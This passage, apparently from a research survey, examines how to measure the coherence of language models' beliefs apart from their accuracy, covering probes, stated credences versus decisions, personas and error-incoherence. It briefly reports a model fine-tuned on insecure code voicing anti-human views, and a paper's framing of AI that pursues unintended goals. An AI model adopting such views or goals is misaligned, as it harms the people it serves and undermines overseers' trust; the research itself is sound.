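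Informativeness penalises repetition, but it doesn't measure whether the answers support each other. The three unrelated mistakes are more informative together than any one of them alone. On the Kenya sheet, "Nairobi is in Kenya" already implies the other four answers for anyone who knows the map, so the whole sheet is no more informative than that one answer.

Support and new information actually trade off exactly. The information in a claim B is −log₂ P(B) bits, so a claim with a one-in-eight chance of being true carries 3 bits. To someone who already accepts A, B adds only −log₂ P(B if A) bits. The difference between the two is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of coherence, which for two claims equals P(B if A)/P(B):

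information B adds to A + log₂(Shogenji score) = −log₂ P(B).

| How A bears on B | P(B) | P(B if A) | Support from A (bits) | Information B adds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 3 |
| A makes B more likely | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| A implies B | 1/8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A score for support alone therefore favours restatement, and a score for information alone favours lists of unrelated facts. A view, in the ordinary sense, belongs mostly in the middle row. For example, someone might believe that Nairobi is Kenya's capital, that Kenya's ministries have their head offices there, and that foreign ambassadors to Kenya live there. Each belief makes the others more likely, but none follows from the others.

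### Is there a view to measure?

A language model may not have a view of the world at all. The forum post *GPT-3, belief, and consistency* compares GPT-3 to a library, which can hold contradictory books without anything being wrong, because it only stores them. If that is right, a coherence score describes a collection of texts rather than the model's beliefs.

Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, suggests that it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system if doing so helps an observer predict what the system will do next. Being predictable is not enough, since a clock is predictable and has no beliefs. An observer can also explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and goals. Wilder therefore thinks this test needs a standard for how a reasonable agent with a given belief would act.

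People's actions give evidence of what they believe. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* gives the example of someone who keeps investing in the S&P 500, an index of American shares. We infer that they expect it to rise, even if they never say so. A language model's behaviour consists mostly of text, and anything in its prompt can affect what it writes. This is one reason to look inside the model instead.

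*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers look for such states with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, for example to tell true statements from false ones.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
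|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks statements correctly where the model ought to know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | The marks obey logic or probability, survive rewording and extend to combinations such as "A and B" | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across subjects | A probe works for numbers but not for cities |
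| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Reversing the mark on "umbrellas keep people dry" doesn't affect its advice for a rainy day |

### Why accuracy appears beside coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a criterion because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe falsehoods. But reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs are what lead to success. They allow that reasonableness might be the better criterion for a model trained on specially selected or artificial text.

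Coherence and accuracy need different tests. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a tester can still check whether the probabilities a model assigns to "even" and "odd" add up to 100%.

Each criterion is also too weak to identify beliefs on its own. Earlier researchers had trained probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that matched the truth only in the original sentences.

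Coherence has the opposite weakness, because many things besides belief are coherent. Suppose a probe marks every truth as false and every falsehood as true. It passes the negation check, since it marks exactly one of each contradictory pair as true. It fails on combinations, because it marks "Nairobi is in Kenya" as false but "Nairobi is in Kenya and Lima is in Kenya" as true. Now suppose another probe marks as true whatever would be true in a world where Nairobi was in Peru. A test of accuracy can reject this probe, but no test of coherence can, because that world is as consistent as ours.

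This complicates measuring coherence separately. Researchers can score the coherence of an internal state without an answer key, but under these criteria they need one to establish that the state is a belief. They will also tend to select states that are already fairly accurate, so a coherent but thoroughly false view might never qualify. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought something like this was unavoidable, because we can't interpret anyone's beliefs without assuming that most of them are true. However, the accuracy requirement applies only to questions the model should find easy. A model that was right about almost everything else could still count as believing that Nairobi is in Peru.

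Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with probes. Large models did well on accuracy. Altering their internal activity along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The study shows that researchers can assess the same internal states for accuracy and coherence and get different verdicts. The two scores have no common scale, though, and some of the incoherence may have come from the probes, so the models weren't necessarily more accurate than coherent.

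### Should a language model be coherent?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model is more like a person, whose beliefs are at fault if they contradict each other, or a library, which can hold books that contradict each other without being at fault. They distinguish being irrational, which means falling short of the norms of rationality, from being arational, which means that the norms don't apply, as with a toaster.

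Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that belief aims at truth. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text aim at predicting what comes next, even when the text is false, so they conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs. But developers usually then train models on human ratings, which can reward truthful answers. The internal states may then acquire truth as an aim and become beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so beliefs should be logically consistent. Joyce's accuracy argument extends this norm to credences.

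Hofweber and colleagues also present the opposing argument, that a model that learns internet text properly should be incoherent because the text is full of contradictions. People, on this argument, can be coherent because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues accept the argument for models trained only to predict text, but reject it for models trained to be truthful.

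Even a model trained to be truthful first learned from contradictory text. When it contradicts itself, it may have failed to form consistent beliefs, or it may be accurately reproducing contradictions in its training data. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to control how incoherent the training data is. Hofweber and colleagues did this in a related experiment with partly artificial text, and found that a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the data. They think this largely supports the view that rational norms affect models, but we would expect the same result if the model were simply reproducing its sources.

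A weak point in Hofweber and colleagues' argument is the step from ratings to truth, because raters can only reward what they believe to be true. They acknowledge this and compare it to the old problem of whether people perceive the world itself or only appearances. Coherence can be measured without solving that problem, since a tester can count contradictions even in a library. The dispute is over whether a bad score is a fault in the model.

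Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to read a credence from a model's own token probabilities. The tester asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and of all the ways to dissent. Then

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent).

Suppose that, when asked about p, the model gives 60% to assent, 20% to dissent and 20% to other replies, such as declining to answer. Its credence in p is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If it gives 30% to assent and 50% to dissent when asked about not-p, its credence in not-p is 37.5%. The two add up to 112.5% rather than 100%, so a tester can use this definition of credence to find incoherence. The definition would not work for a model that lies, because it treats the model's answers as sincere.

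### Comparing stated beliefs with decisions

If a model has a single view of a question, its decisions should fit its stated probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical diagnoses. A doctor might give each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnose it in only some of them. If the diagnosed patients are more likely to have the disease than the rest, the 30% doesn't reflect everything the doctor knows.

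The researchers used four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each, and four model set-ups: GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of task and set-up, the models' decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out. The amount left out was usually small. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. The researchers also tested whether models became more inclined to diagnose a disease as their stated probability of it rose, as they should. Only Llama clearly failed this test, and only on cases of fever.

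The comparison with true diagnoses requires an answer key but doesn't measure accuracy. A model could give every patient far too high a probability and still pass, as long as its decisions revealed nothing more about the diagnosis than those probabilities did. Raw agreement, by contrast, needs no answer key but depends heavily on accuracy.

A model's decisions can fit its probabilities even when those probabilities break the laws of probability. Yamin and colleagues also ran the total probability check, using different kinds of patient as the possible cases. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

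### One number behind sixteen responses

In their main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred one number from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest, so they needed no answer key. They used 500 cases from each of three domains.

| Domain | Unknown fact | Plain decision |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Does this patient have chronic kidney disease? | Whether to screen the patient |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | Is this player a werewolf? | Whether to vote the player out |
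| Social science experiments | Does condition A produce a higher average response than condition B? | Which condition to test next |

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the fact was, either as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice of five ranges. One simply asked for a decision. The other twelve presented decisions at four probability thresholds in three framings. For the 20% threshold, for example, one prompt told the model to screen a patient whose chance of disease was at least 20%. Another told it that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4p is more than 1 − p, or when p is above 20%. All three framings therefore call for the same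 decision.

The researchers assumed that each case had one number z, between 0 and 1, standing for the model's belief. They linked it to each yes-or-no decision by a formula that we can write as

odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of the threshold)^β,

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and β, which must be positive, measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. For a threshold of 20%, the formula gives the following chances of acting.

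| Belief (z) | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 75% | 99.5% |

The formula allows for some randomness, but a stronger belief must always make the action more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could in principle encode any behaviour, so there would be no reason to call it a belief.

After fitting the formulas on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on new cases. They inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses. Scores were much lower for less capable models, and generally rose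 with general capability across the nine models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible formulas, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

A model might do well here by having a separate habit for each prompt. Suppose it always gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. At 60%, that bet gains 0.8 points on average. Someone who had seen the habit before could predict the refusal, so the model would look coherent. To test for this, the researchers fitted one formula to two framings and tested it on the third, did the same with domains, and then held out a framing and a domain together. Predictions for the most capable models remained very accurate, with near-perfect ranking and 60% to 80% of the variation explained. Predictions for weaker models got worse. Those models often needed a higher probability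 to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. The strongest models mostly didn't.

For the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the other responses combined. Asking such a model for a probability is therefore a good way to measure its belief, at least for questions of this kind.

### How a false belief can score well

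Smolin and Wilder's main score, concordance, does not depend on the true outcomes, such as who had kidney disease, which player was a werewolf or how the experiments came out. They used those outcomes only for a side check like the one by Yamin and colleagues.

A false belief can therefore count as coherent if a model applies it consistently. A model's answers might imply that kidney disease mainly affects the young, when it is more common in old age. The model might give a 25-year-old a 40% chance of having the disease and an 80-year-old a 3% chance, screen only the younger patient, and accept bets that match those probabilities. Its concordance could equal that of a model with good medical knowledge, even though it screens the wrong people.

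Uninformative answers pass many probability checks, but they don't get a high concordance score. A model whose answers vary at random around 50% has a concordance of about 0.5, and if a model gives every patient the same answer, there are no differences to predict.

The test covers only one fact at a time. A model could have a stable credence for each of 500 patients, averaging 60%, while also believing that only one in seven people like them has the disease. The test would not detect that these beliefs fit together badly. A high concordance shows that the model has one view of each patient's chance of disease, but not that its beliefs about kidneys fit its beliefs about blood pressure.

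### Whose view is it?

A score also needs an owner. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for the thing that has a model's beliefs:

- The model itself has the same trained numbers in every conversation, but it can behave very differently from one conversation to another.
- A particular computer is a poor candidate because servers in different cities may handle successive parts of one conversation, and each server handles many conversations at once.
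- A "virtual instance" is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever computers do the work.
- A "thread" is the whole conversation, even if the company switches models partway through.
- A persona is a character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to be.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because a model carries much more than the visible text from one token to the next. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line and guided the words leading up to the rhyme. A different model that took over halfway through the line would have the words so far but not the plan, and might choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin also think two views based on personas are promising, one on which a persona belongs to a single conversation and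 one on which it belongs to the model.

Scoring each character a model plays separately, rather than pooling their answers, can completely change a coherence score. Suppose a model plays two characters equally often, one that always answers "yes" to a question and one that always answers "no". Each character is perfectly consistent, but the pooled answers get the worst possible score for a yes-or-no question. Accuracy has to be measured on the same answers as coherence, because it also changes with pooling. If "yes" is correct, the "yes" character is 100% accurate, while the pooled answers are 50% accurate.

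Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the individual conversation. They took 30 cases from each domain, had two models reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better. So the belief depends partly on the model and partly on the individual conversation.

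Personas have a basis in the model's internal activity. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to express anti-human views in answers unrelated to code. Later work traced such changes to directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that the internal signal for whether a claim is true can depend on the character being played. If so, even a probe may detect a persona's view rather than an underlying view of the model's.

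Beckmann and Butlin describe the character that emerges from such training as broadly coherent. This seems to conflict with the fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 that gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. That model may have switched between personas that were each coherent, but this explanation needs a careful test. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona partly by its broadly coherent beliefs, so anyone who divides answers among personas until each group is consistent will find coherent personas whatever the model does. A fair test has to identify the persona by something other than consistency, such as the instructions in the prompt, before scoring its answers.

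### From pairs of answers to a whole

None of these tests scores a large body of different claims. One way to do so is to judge small groups of claims and combine the judgments. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) uses a language model to build a *coherence graph*, which links related claims and gives each link a weight from −1, for claims that conflict, to 1, for claims that fit together. A separate program then looks for the best way to divide the claims into accepted and rejected. In the standard version of this method, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Thagard, a positive link is satisfied if both claims are accepted or both are rejected, and a negative link is satisfied if only one is accepted.

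The five claims about Nairobi make ten pairs. If we give every link the same strength, the four answer sheets score as follows.

| Answer sheet | Correct answers | Links satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya sheet | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Peru sheet | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Kenya sheet with a slip | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Peru sheet with a slip | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

In this example, the scores completely separate coherence from accuracy. Reversing every answer never changes which links are satisfied, so a sheet of true answers and its exact opposite always get the same coherence score. To choose between them, we need information from outside the graph, such as an observation.

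The quality of the score depends on the graph. In the past, people almost always built these graphs by hand. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (2025) tests whether language models can build them, using sets of claims generated from known graphs, and reports promising results from models optimised for reasoning. However, a model that misunderstands how claims are related will still draw the wrong links.

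Links between pairs of claims can also miss a conflict among three claims when any two of them are consistent. In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) compare this problem to the Penrose triangle, a drawing in which every corner looks possible but the whole object is not. They found that language models can reasonably rate how consistent claims are. They also outline a way to combine these ratings using sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about when local pieces of information fit together into a whole.

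Systematic coherence adds three things to consistency, and support is the one closest to having a good measure. Shogenji's formula and competing formulas measure support when the probabilities are known, and coherence graphs estimate it when they are not. Philosophers still disagree about which formula is best.

Measurement of explanation is further behind. Kenya's ministries are in Nairobi because it is the capital, and not the other way round. Shogenji's score and a link in a graph of this kind are the same in both directions, so neither can show which fact explains the other. Predicting a model's responses from one hidden number explains the responses to an observer, but it doesn't show that any of the model's beliefs explains another.

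Scope, meaning how much of the world a connected view covers, has no good measure either. Counting information gives credit for any new claim, even one unconnected to the rest, and uniformity shows only that one probe works across several subjects. Smolin and Wilder's tests across domains show that the same rule links belief to action in medicine, games and social science. But a model could pass them with three unrelated bodies of belief, the kind of division that BonJour counted against a system's coherence.

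## How can the influence of accuracy be removed from a coherence score?

A more accurate model usually gives more consistent answers, because correct answers to the same question agree. Suppose each yes-or-no question is asked in two wordings and the model's errors are independent. A model that is right 95% of the time will give matching answers on 90.5% of the questions, while one that is right 80% of the time will do so on 68%. Accuracy is therefore a *confounder*, a factor that changes a score but isn't what the tester wants to measure.

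### Comparing pairs that are equally accurate

Language models can often recall a fact in one language but not in another. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tried to recover such facts by having models work in a language other than the question's. One model was asked in Italian where an Argentine lawyer had studied. It wrongly guessed the University of Buenos Aires when it worked in English, but found the right answer, La Plata, when it chose to work in Spanish.

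Methods like this made answers more accurate, and they also made the answers to one question in different languages agree more often. The researchers wanted to know whether the second improvement was only a by-product of the first. They sorted pairs of answers into three groups, or *strata*: both right, one right and both wrong. For the ordinary method, where the model answers directly in the question's language, they calculated how often the pairs in each group agreed. They then worked out how much agreement a new method would produce if it changed only the sizes of the groups:

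expected agreement = sum over the groups of (old agreement rate in the group × new share of pairs in the group).

Here is an invented example with 100 pairs.

| Group | Pairs, old method | Old agreement rate | Pairs, new method | Expected to agree | Actually agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One right | 30 | 0% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 30% | 20 | 6 | 12 |
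| All pairs | 100 | 49% | 100 | 66 | 72 |

Agreement rises from 49% to 72%. Greater accuracy alone would have raised it to 66%, so accuracy accounts for 17 of the 23 percentage points, and something else accounts for the other 6.

The real results were similar. Agreement was 49.8% with the ordinary method and 74.1% when the model worked through each question in 13 languages and combined the results. The second figure is 6 points above the expected 68.1%. The gain beyond expectation was about 4 points when the model chose a single language to work in, and less than 2 points when it reasoned first in the question's own language.

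Diskind and colleagues checked these gains with two statistical tests. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares the methods within each group and then pools the comparisons. Logistic regression estimates how much the method changes the odds of agreement when the group stays the same, and it showed that the 13-language method multiplied those odds by about 2.4. In both tests, the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference was below 0.001. In their standard form, however, the tests treat every pair as independent, and 13 answers to one question make 78 overlapping pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger than these probabilities indicate.

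Two right answers to a factual question almost always agree, and a right answer almost never agrees with a wrong one, so most of the information about coherence comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong. In the invented table, the extra 6 points mean that agreement among those pairs doubled, from 30% to 60%. In the real experiment, the 13-language method was right about 72% of the time, so both answers were wrong in at most about 28% of pairs. If all the extra agreement came from these pairs, their agreement rate rose by at least 21 points. The researchers call this an intrinsic gain in consistency, but much of it may be the model repeating its mistakes more often.

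That would not be surprising, because the method sends every question through the same 13 languages, whatever language it is asked in. Two versions of a question will therefore tend to pick up the same mistakes. Some of the gain may also come from pairs that are both right. A language model judged agreement separately from correctness, so it could have marked two correct answers as conflicting when one gave a company's full name and the other its abbreviation.

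A large improvement in accuracy can also distort the calculation by changing the mix of questions that the model still gets wrong. Suppose the 30 wrong pairs under the old method consist of 10 firm misconceptions, which agree 90% of the time, and 20 guesses, which never agree. Together they give the 30% in the table. If the new method corrects ten of the guesses and changes nothing else, 9 of the remaining 20 wrong pairs agree. The calculation then gives 3 points of agreement beyond expectation, even though agreement hasn't increased on any question that the model still gets wrong. Comparing only the questions that both methods get wrong would avoid this.

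Stratifying can also remove too much. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly in either wording. One makes the same mistakes in both wordings, so it always agrees with itself. The other never gets the same question wrong twice, so it agrees with itself only 60% of the time. The sizes of the three groups determine agreement on such questions, so stratifying attributes the whole 40-point difference to accuracy. Comparing each model with the 68% agreement expected from independent errors works better here, because the first model is 32 points above that figure and the second is 8 points below it.

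### Should a model be consistent when it is wrong?

Diskind and colleagues value consistency whether or not the answers are right, because it makes a model's behaviour predictable. In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) wanted models to be consistent only when they are right, so they scored consistency separately for right and wrong answers.

The researchers first recorded a model's answer to a question and had another model invent similar alternatives. They then asked the question 20 more times as multiple choice, with the original answer, three of the alternatives and "unsure" as the options. The score was the share of times the model picked its original answer. They averaged these scores separately for right and wrong answers. Half of the 6,000 questions were about things no model could have known, such as the year a made-up person died. Any definite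 answer to these was invented, and the score measured how often the model chose it again.

One study tested 26 models, all of which have since been overtaken by newer ones. A model was usually more consistent when it was right, but the models that were most consistent when right also tended to be most consistent when wrong. The correlation between the two was about 0.8, or 0.51 when the prompt included examples of admitting ignorance. Larger models were more consistent in both cases. Models therefore seem to differ in a general tendency to stick to their answers, whether those are true or false.

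Scoring consistency separately for right and wrong answers also lets us correct for accuracy. Suppose two models both have a consistency of 0.95 when right and 0.5 when wrong, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their overall scores are 0.905 and 0.77, and the gap comes entirely from the difference in accuracy. If we give right and wrong answers equal weight, both models score 0.725. Demographers make a similar correction for age when they compare death rates between countries. The correction is imperfect because a more accurate model's errors tend to be on harder questions.

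Agreement in error depends heavily on the type of question. In the finance experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 48% of the errors on the first level of an exam for financial analysts came with high agreement. The figure was 58% on the harder second level and 83% on questions that required calculations from financial tables. The models tended to repeat the same mistake on these last questions, even though the lack of listed options left far more possible wrong answers. A score for consistency in error therefore describes a model only on the kind of question tested.

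Such consistency is a problem if the score uses agreement to screen out errors, since a repeated error will pass. There is no reason to penalise it if the score is meant to measure coherence, because repeated false answers fit together as well as repeated true ones.

Zheng and colleagues' overall score for questions on known facts shows how far the two purposes can diverge:

score = share right × consistency when right − share wrong × consistency when wrong.

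Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right with a consistency of 0.9, gets 30% wrong with a consistency of 0.7, and declines to answer the rest. It scores 0.54 − 0.21 = 0.33. If its consistency when wrong fell to 0.4, its score would rise to 0.42. The model would be a better source of facts because its errors would be easier to detect, but its answers would be less coherent.

### Questions with no wrong answer

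Another approach is to ask questions on which accuracy can't vary. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) used questions with two or more correct answers. For example, the sequence 2, 4 could continue with 6 or 8, depending on whether the rule is to add 2 or to double. A model that continues with 6 shouldn't then explain that the rule is to double. Average consistency ranged from 67% to 82%, and more capable models did better. Even the most consistent models usually gave a good deal of probability to the alternatives, and models' judgments of their own consistency were poor.

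Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs change as a text continues. They argue that questions with an answer key are unsuitable for this because a model's ability to solve the task obscures its consistency, so they wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct.

Suppose, for example, that a model has to arrange a meeting and can choose Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, all of which are free. If it picks Tuesday but later writes the invitations for Wednesday, it has been inconsistent, although neither day was a wrong choice.

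Tsujimura and colleagues found that making models larger did not by itself make their beliefs more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also led to more logical failures. The researchers call this seemingly contradictory, and conclude that consistent beliefs need not come with consistency on the surface. A model could keep to one choice, such as Tuesday, and still reason badly from it, for example by working out the wrong date.

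Larger models often give more consistent answers to ordinary factual questions, but they also get more of those questions right. If their advantage in consistency came mostly from accuracy, we would expect it to shrink when every answer is correct, and Tsujimura and colleagues' result on size suggests that it does. Bartsch and colleagues found that consistency rises with capability, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because more capable models usually differ in training as well as size.

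These questions also have limits. A tester still has to check for habits such as always picking the first option. A coherent model may be indifferent between the three days, so only changing its answer within a conversation counts against it. The questions remove differences in accuracy but not in ability, since keeping track of a long text is a skill. A model that is consistent about which day it chose may still contradict itself about medicine, where its answers depend on what it has learned.

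### Plotting accuracy against stability

Accuracy and consistency can also be plotted on the same graph. In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with the options in ten different orders and calculated the share of versions of each question that the model got right. They then plotted the share of questions that the model got right in at least 10% of versions, at least 20%, and so on up to 100%. The curve falls as the threshold rises, and it falls more slowly for models whose right answers stay right when the options are reordered.

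The table shows four of their eight models on questions from a medical licensing exam. The last column is a summary index based on the whole curve.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in every version | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 65.9% | 33.2% | 0.424 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.8% | 39.0% | 0.318 |
| BioMistral-7B | 33.8% | 3.4% | 0.107 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.8% | 4.9% | 0.100 |

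The first model is more accurate on average, but the second answers more questions correctly every time. A hospital that needs the right answer regardless of how a question is laid out might prefer the second. The last two models have the same average accuracy, so the small difference in how often they are right every time must reflect something other than average accuracy. The curve is most useful for removing the influence of accuracy when comparing models matched in this way.

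The method doesn't otherwise separate coherence from accuracy, because it counts only right answers as consistent. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten versions of a question scores zero for consistency on it, as does a model that picks wrong options at random. The Peru sheet would therefore score zero even if a model repeated it every time.

The summary index is even closer to plain accuracy. A question that a model gets right in 7 of 10 versions counts towards the curve at every threshold up to 0.7, so it contributes 0.7 to the area under the curve. Averaged over all questions, that area is the model's average accuracy. Cavalin and colleagues multiply it by a measure of how close the curve is to the flat line of a perfect model. The gap between the curve and that line is the area missing from under the curve, so the second factor is also roughly average accuracy.

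The index should therefore be close to average accuracy squared, and it is. The first model in the table has an average accuracy of 0.659, which squares to 0.434, and its index is 0.424. The square is within about 0.02 of the index for all eight models on three of the four sets of questions, though the difference reaches 0.09 on the fourth. This method's useful evidence about stability is therefore in the shape of the curve rather than the index.

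### The share of error that varies

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide error into a consistent part and a variable part. Suppose someone who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale three times, and it shows 72, 74 and 76 kg. The average reading is 4 kg too high, which gives a squared *bias* of 16. The *variance* of the readings around their average is 2.7. The two add up to the average squared error, 18.7, so variance accounts for 14% of it. The paper calls this share *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if all of a model's errors are consistent and 1 if all are inconsistent.

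The measure was developed to study how advanced AI is likely to fail. An AI might consistently pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures resemble industrial accidents. In the first case most of its error would be bias, and in the second most would be variance.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from several models. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence rose with size, although the trend was noisy. They concluded that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate this kind of failure.

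Graham and colleagues re-analysed the data and objected to the measure. They showed that on multiple-choice questions it is close to a simple ratio:

error-incoherence ≈ share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer / share of answers that are wrong.

They ran the original team's code on made-up sets of nine answers to a three-option question. The last column adds each set's entropy, which depends only on how the answers are spread across the options.

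| Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 1.10 |

The first two sets are equally spread out, with eight identical answers and one exception. In the first, the exception is the only wrong answer, so the ratio is 1/1. In the second, the eight identical answers are wrong, so the ratio is 1/8. A model that is almost always right therefore gets the worst possible score, slightly worse than a model that chooses at random.

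These scores follow from the definition, and Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can have less error but more error-incoherence. If a model's only errors are occasional slips, all of its errors are inconsistent. The measure describes the kind of error a model makes, but it is a poor guide to how well the model's answers fit together.

It also fails to remove the influence of accuracy. In this invented example, two models answer 100 questions ten times each.

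| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 50 | 10 |
| Questions with the right answer every time | 0 | 40 |
| Other questions | 50, each right 8 times in 10 | 50, each right 9 times in 10 |
| Answers that differ from the most common one | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 150 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The larger model departs from its usual answer half as often as the smaller one, but its error-incoherence is twice as high. Its usual answer is correct on 40 questions that the smaller model consistently gets wrong. It therefore makes many fewer consistent errors, so departures from its usual answer make up a larger share of its errors.

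Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures on the original data, using three families of models and the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. They measured the entropy of the answers, how often two answers to a question differ, how often an answer differs from the most common one, and how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right. In each family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of the three families. The four measures showed the same pattern on a set of very hard science questions.

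The two sets of results are compatible because variance can become a larger share of the error even as the answers vary less. Hägele and colleagues found that on the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance as models grew. They got similar results from two other ways of splitting the error, but both divide variance by total error, so the objection still applies.

The re-analysis doesn't settle whether larger models are more coherent, because accuracy affects its measures too. Larger models are right more often, which by itself makes their answers vary less. Researchers could test whether size has any further effect by comparing how much the models' answers vary on questions that all of them usually get wrong.

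Another of Hägele and colleagues' results is less vulnerable to the influence of accuracy. They divided each model's answers to a question into those that followed more reasoning than usual for that question and those that followed less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, was substantially higher after longer reasoning. When total error is about the same, a larger share due to variance means more variance, so in this comparison the measure detects a difference in stability that accuracy can't explain.

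### Choosing a remedy

If measuring coherence separately from accuracy means measuring it without an answer key, the only suitable method is to ask questions that have no wrong answer. The other methods use the key to correct the score, so they can't be applied directly to forecasts about next year or to problems whose answers nobody can check. A tester could estimate the correction from similar questions with known answers, but would have to assume that the model behaves the same way on both sets of questions.

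If measuring coherence separately from accuracy means making the two statistically independent, the best options are to compare groups of equal accuracy or to give right and wrong answers fixed weights. These methods remove the agreement a model gets just by being right more often, but the remaining score may still be related to accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that models with a better record on known facts were also more consistent in their wrong answers, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.64 depending on the prompt. Being right more often can't directly raise a score based only on wrong answers, so the relationship between coherence and accuracy seems to involve more than how the score is calculated.

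If separating coherence from accuracy means changing coherence without changing accuracy, the tester has to compare the same model before and after an intervention. Diskind and colleagues come closest to doing this, but their 13-language method raised accuracy by about 18 points as well as raising agreement. Their result shows that agreement can increase by more than accuracy explains. To show that agreement can increase on its own, a study would have to make a model more consistent without changing its accuracy.

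## What happens to accuracy when a model is made more coherent?

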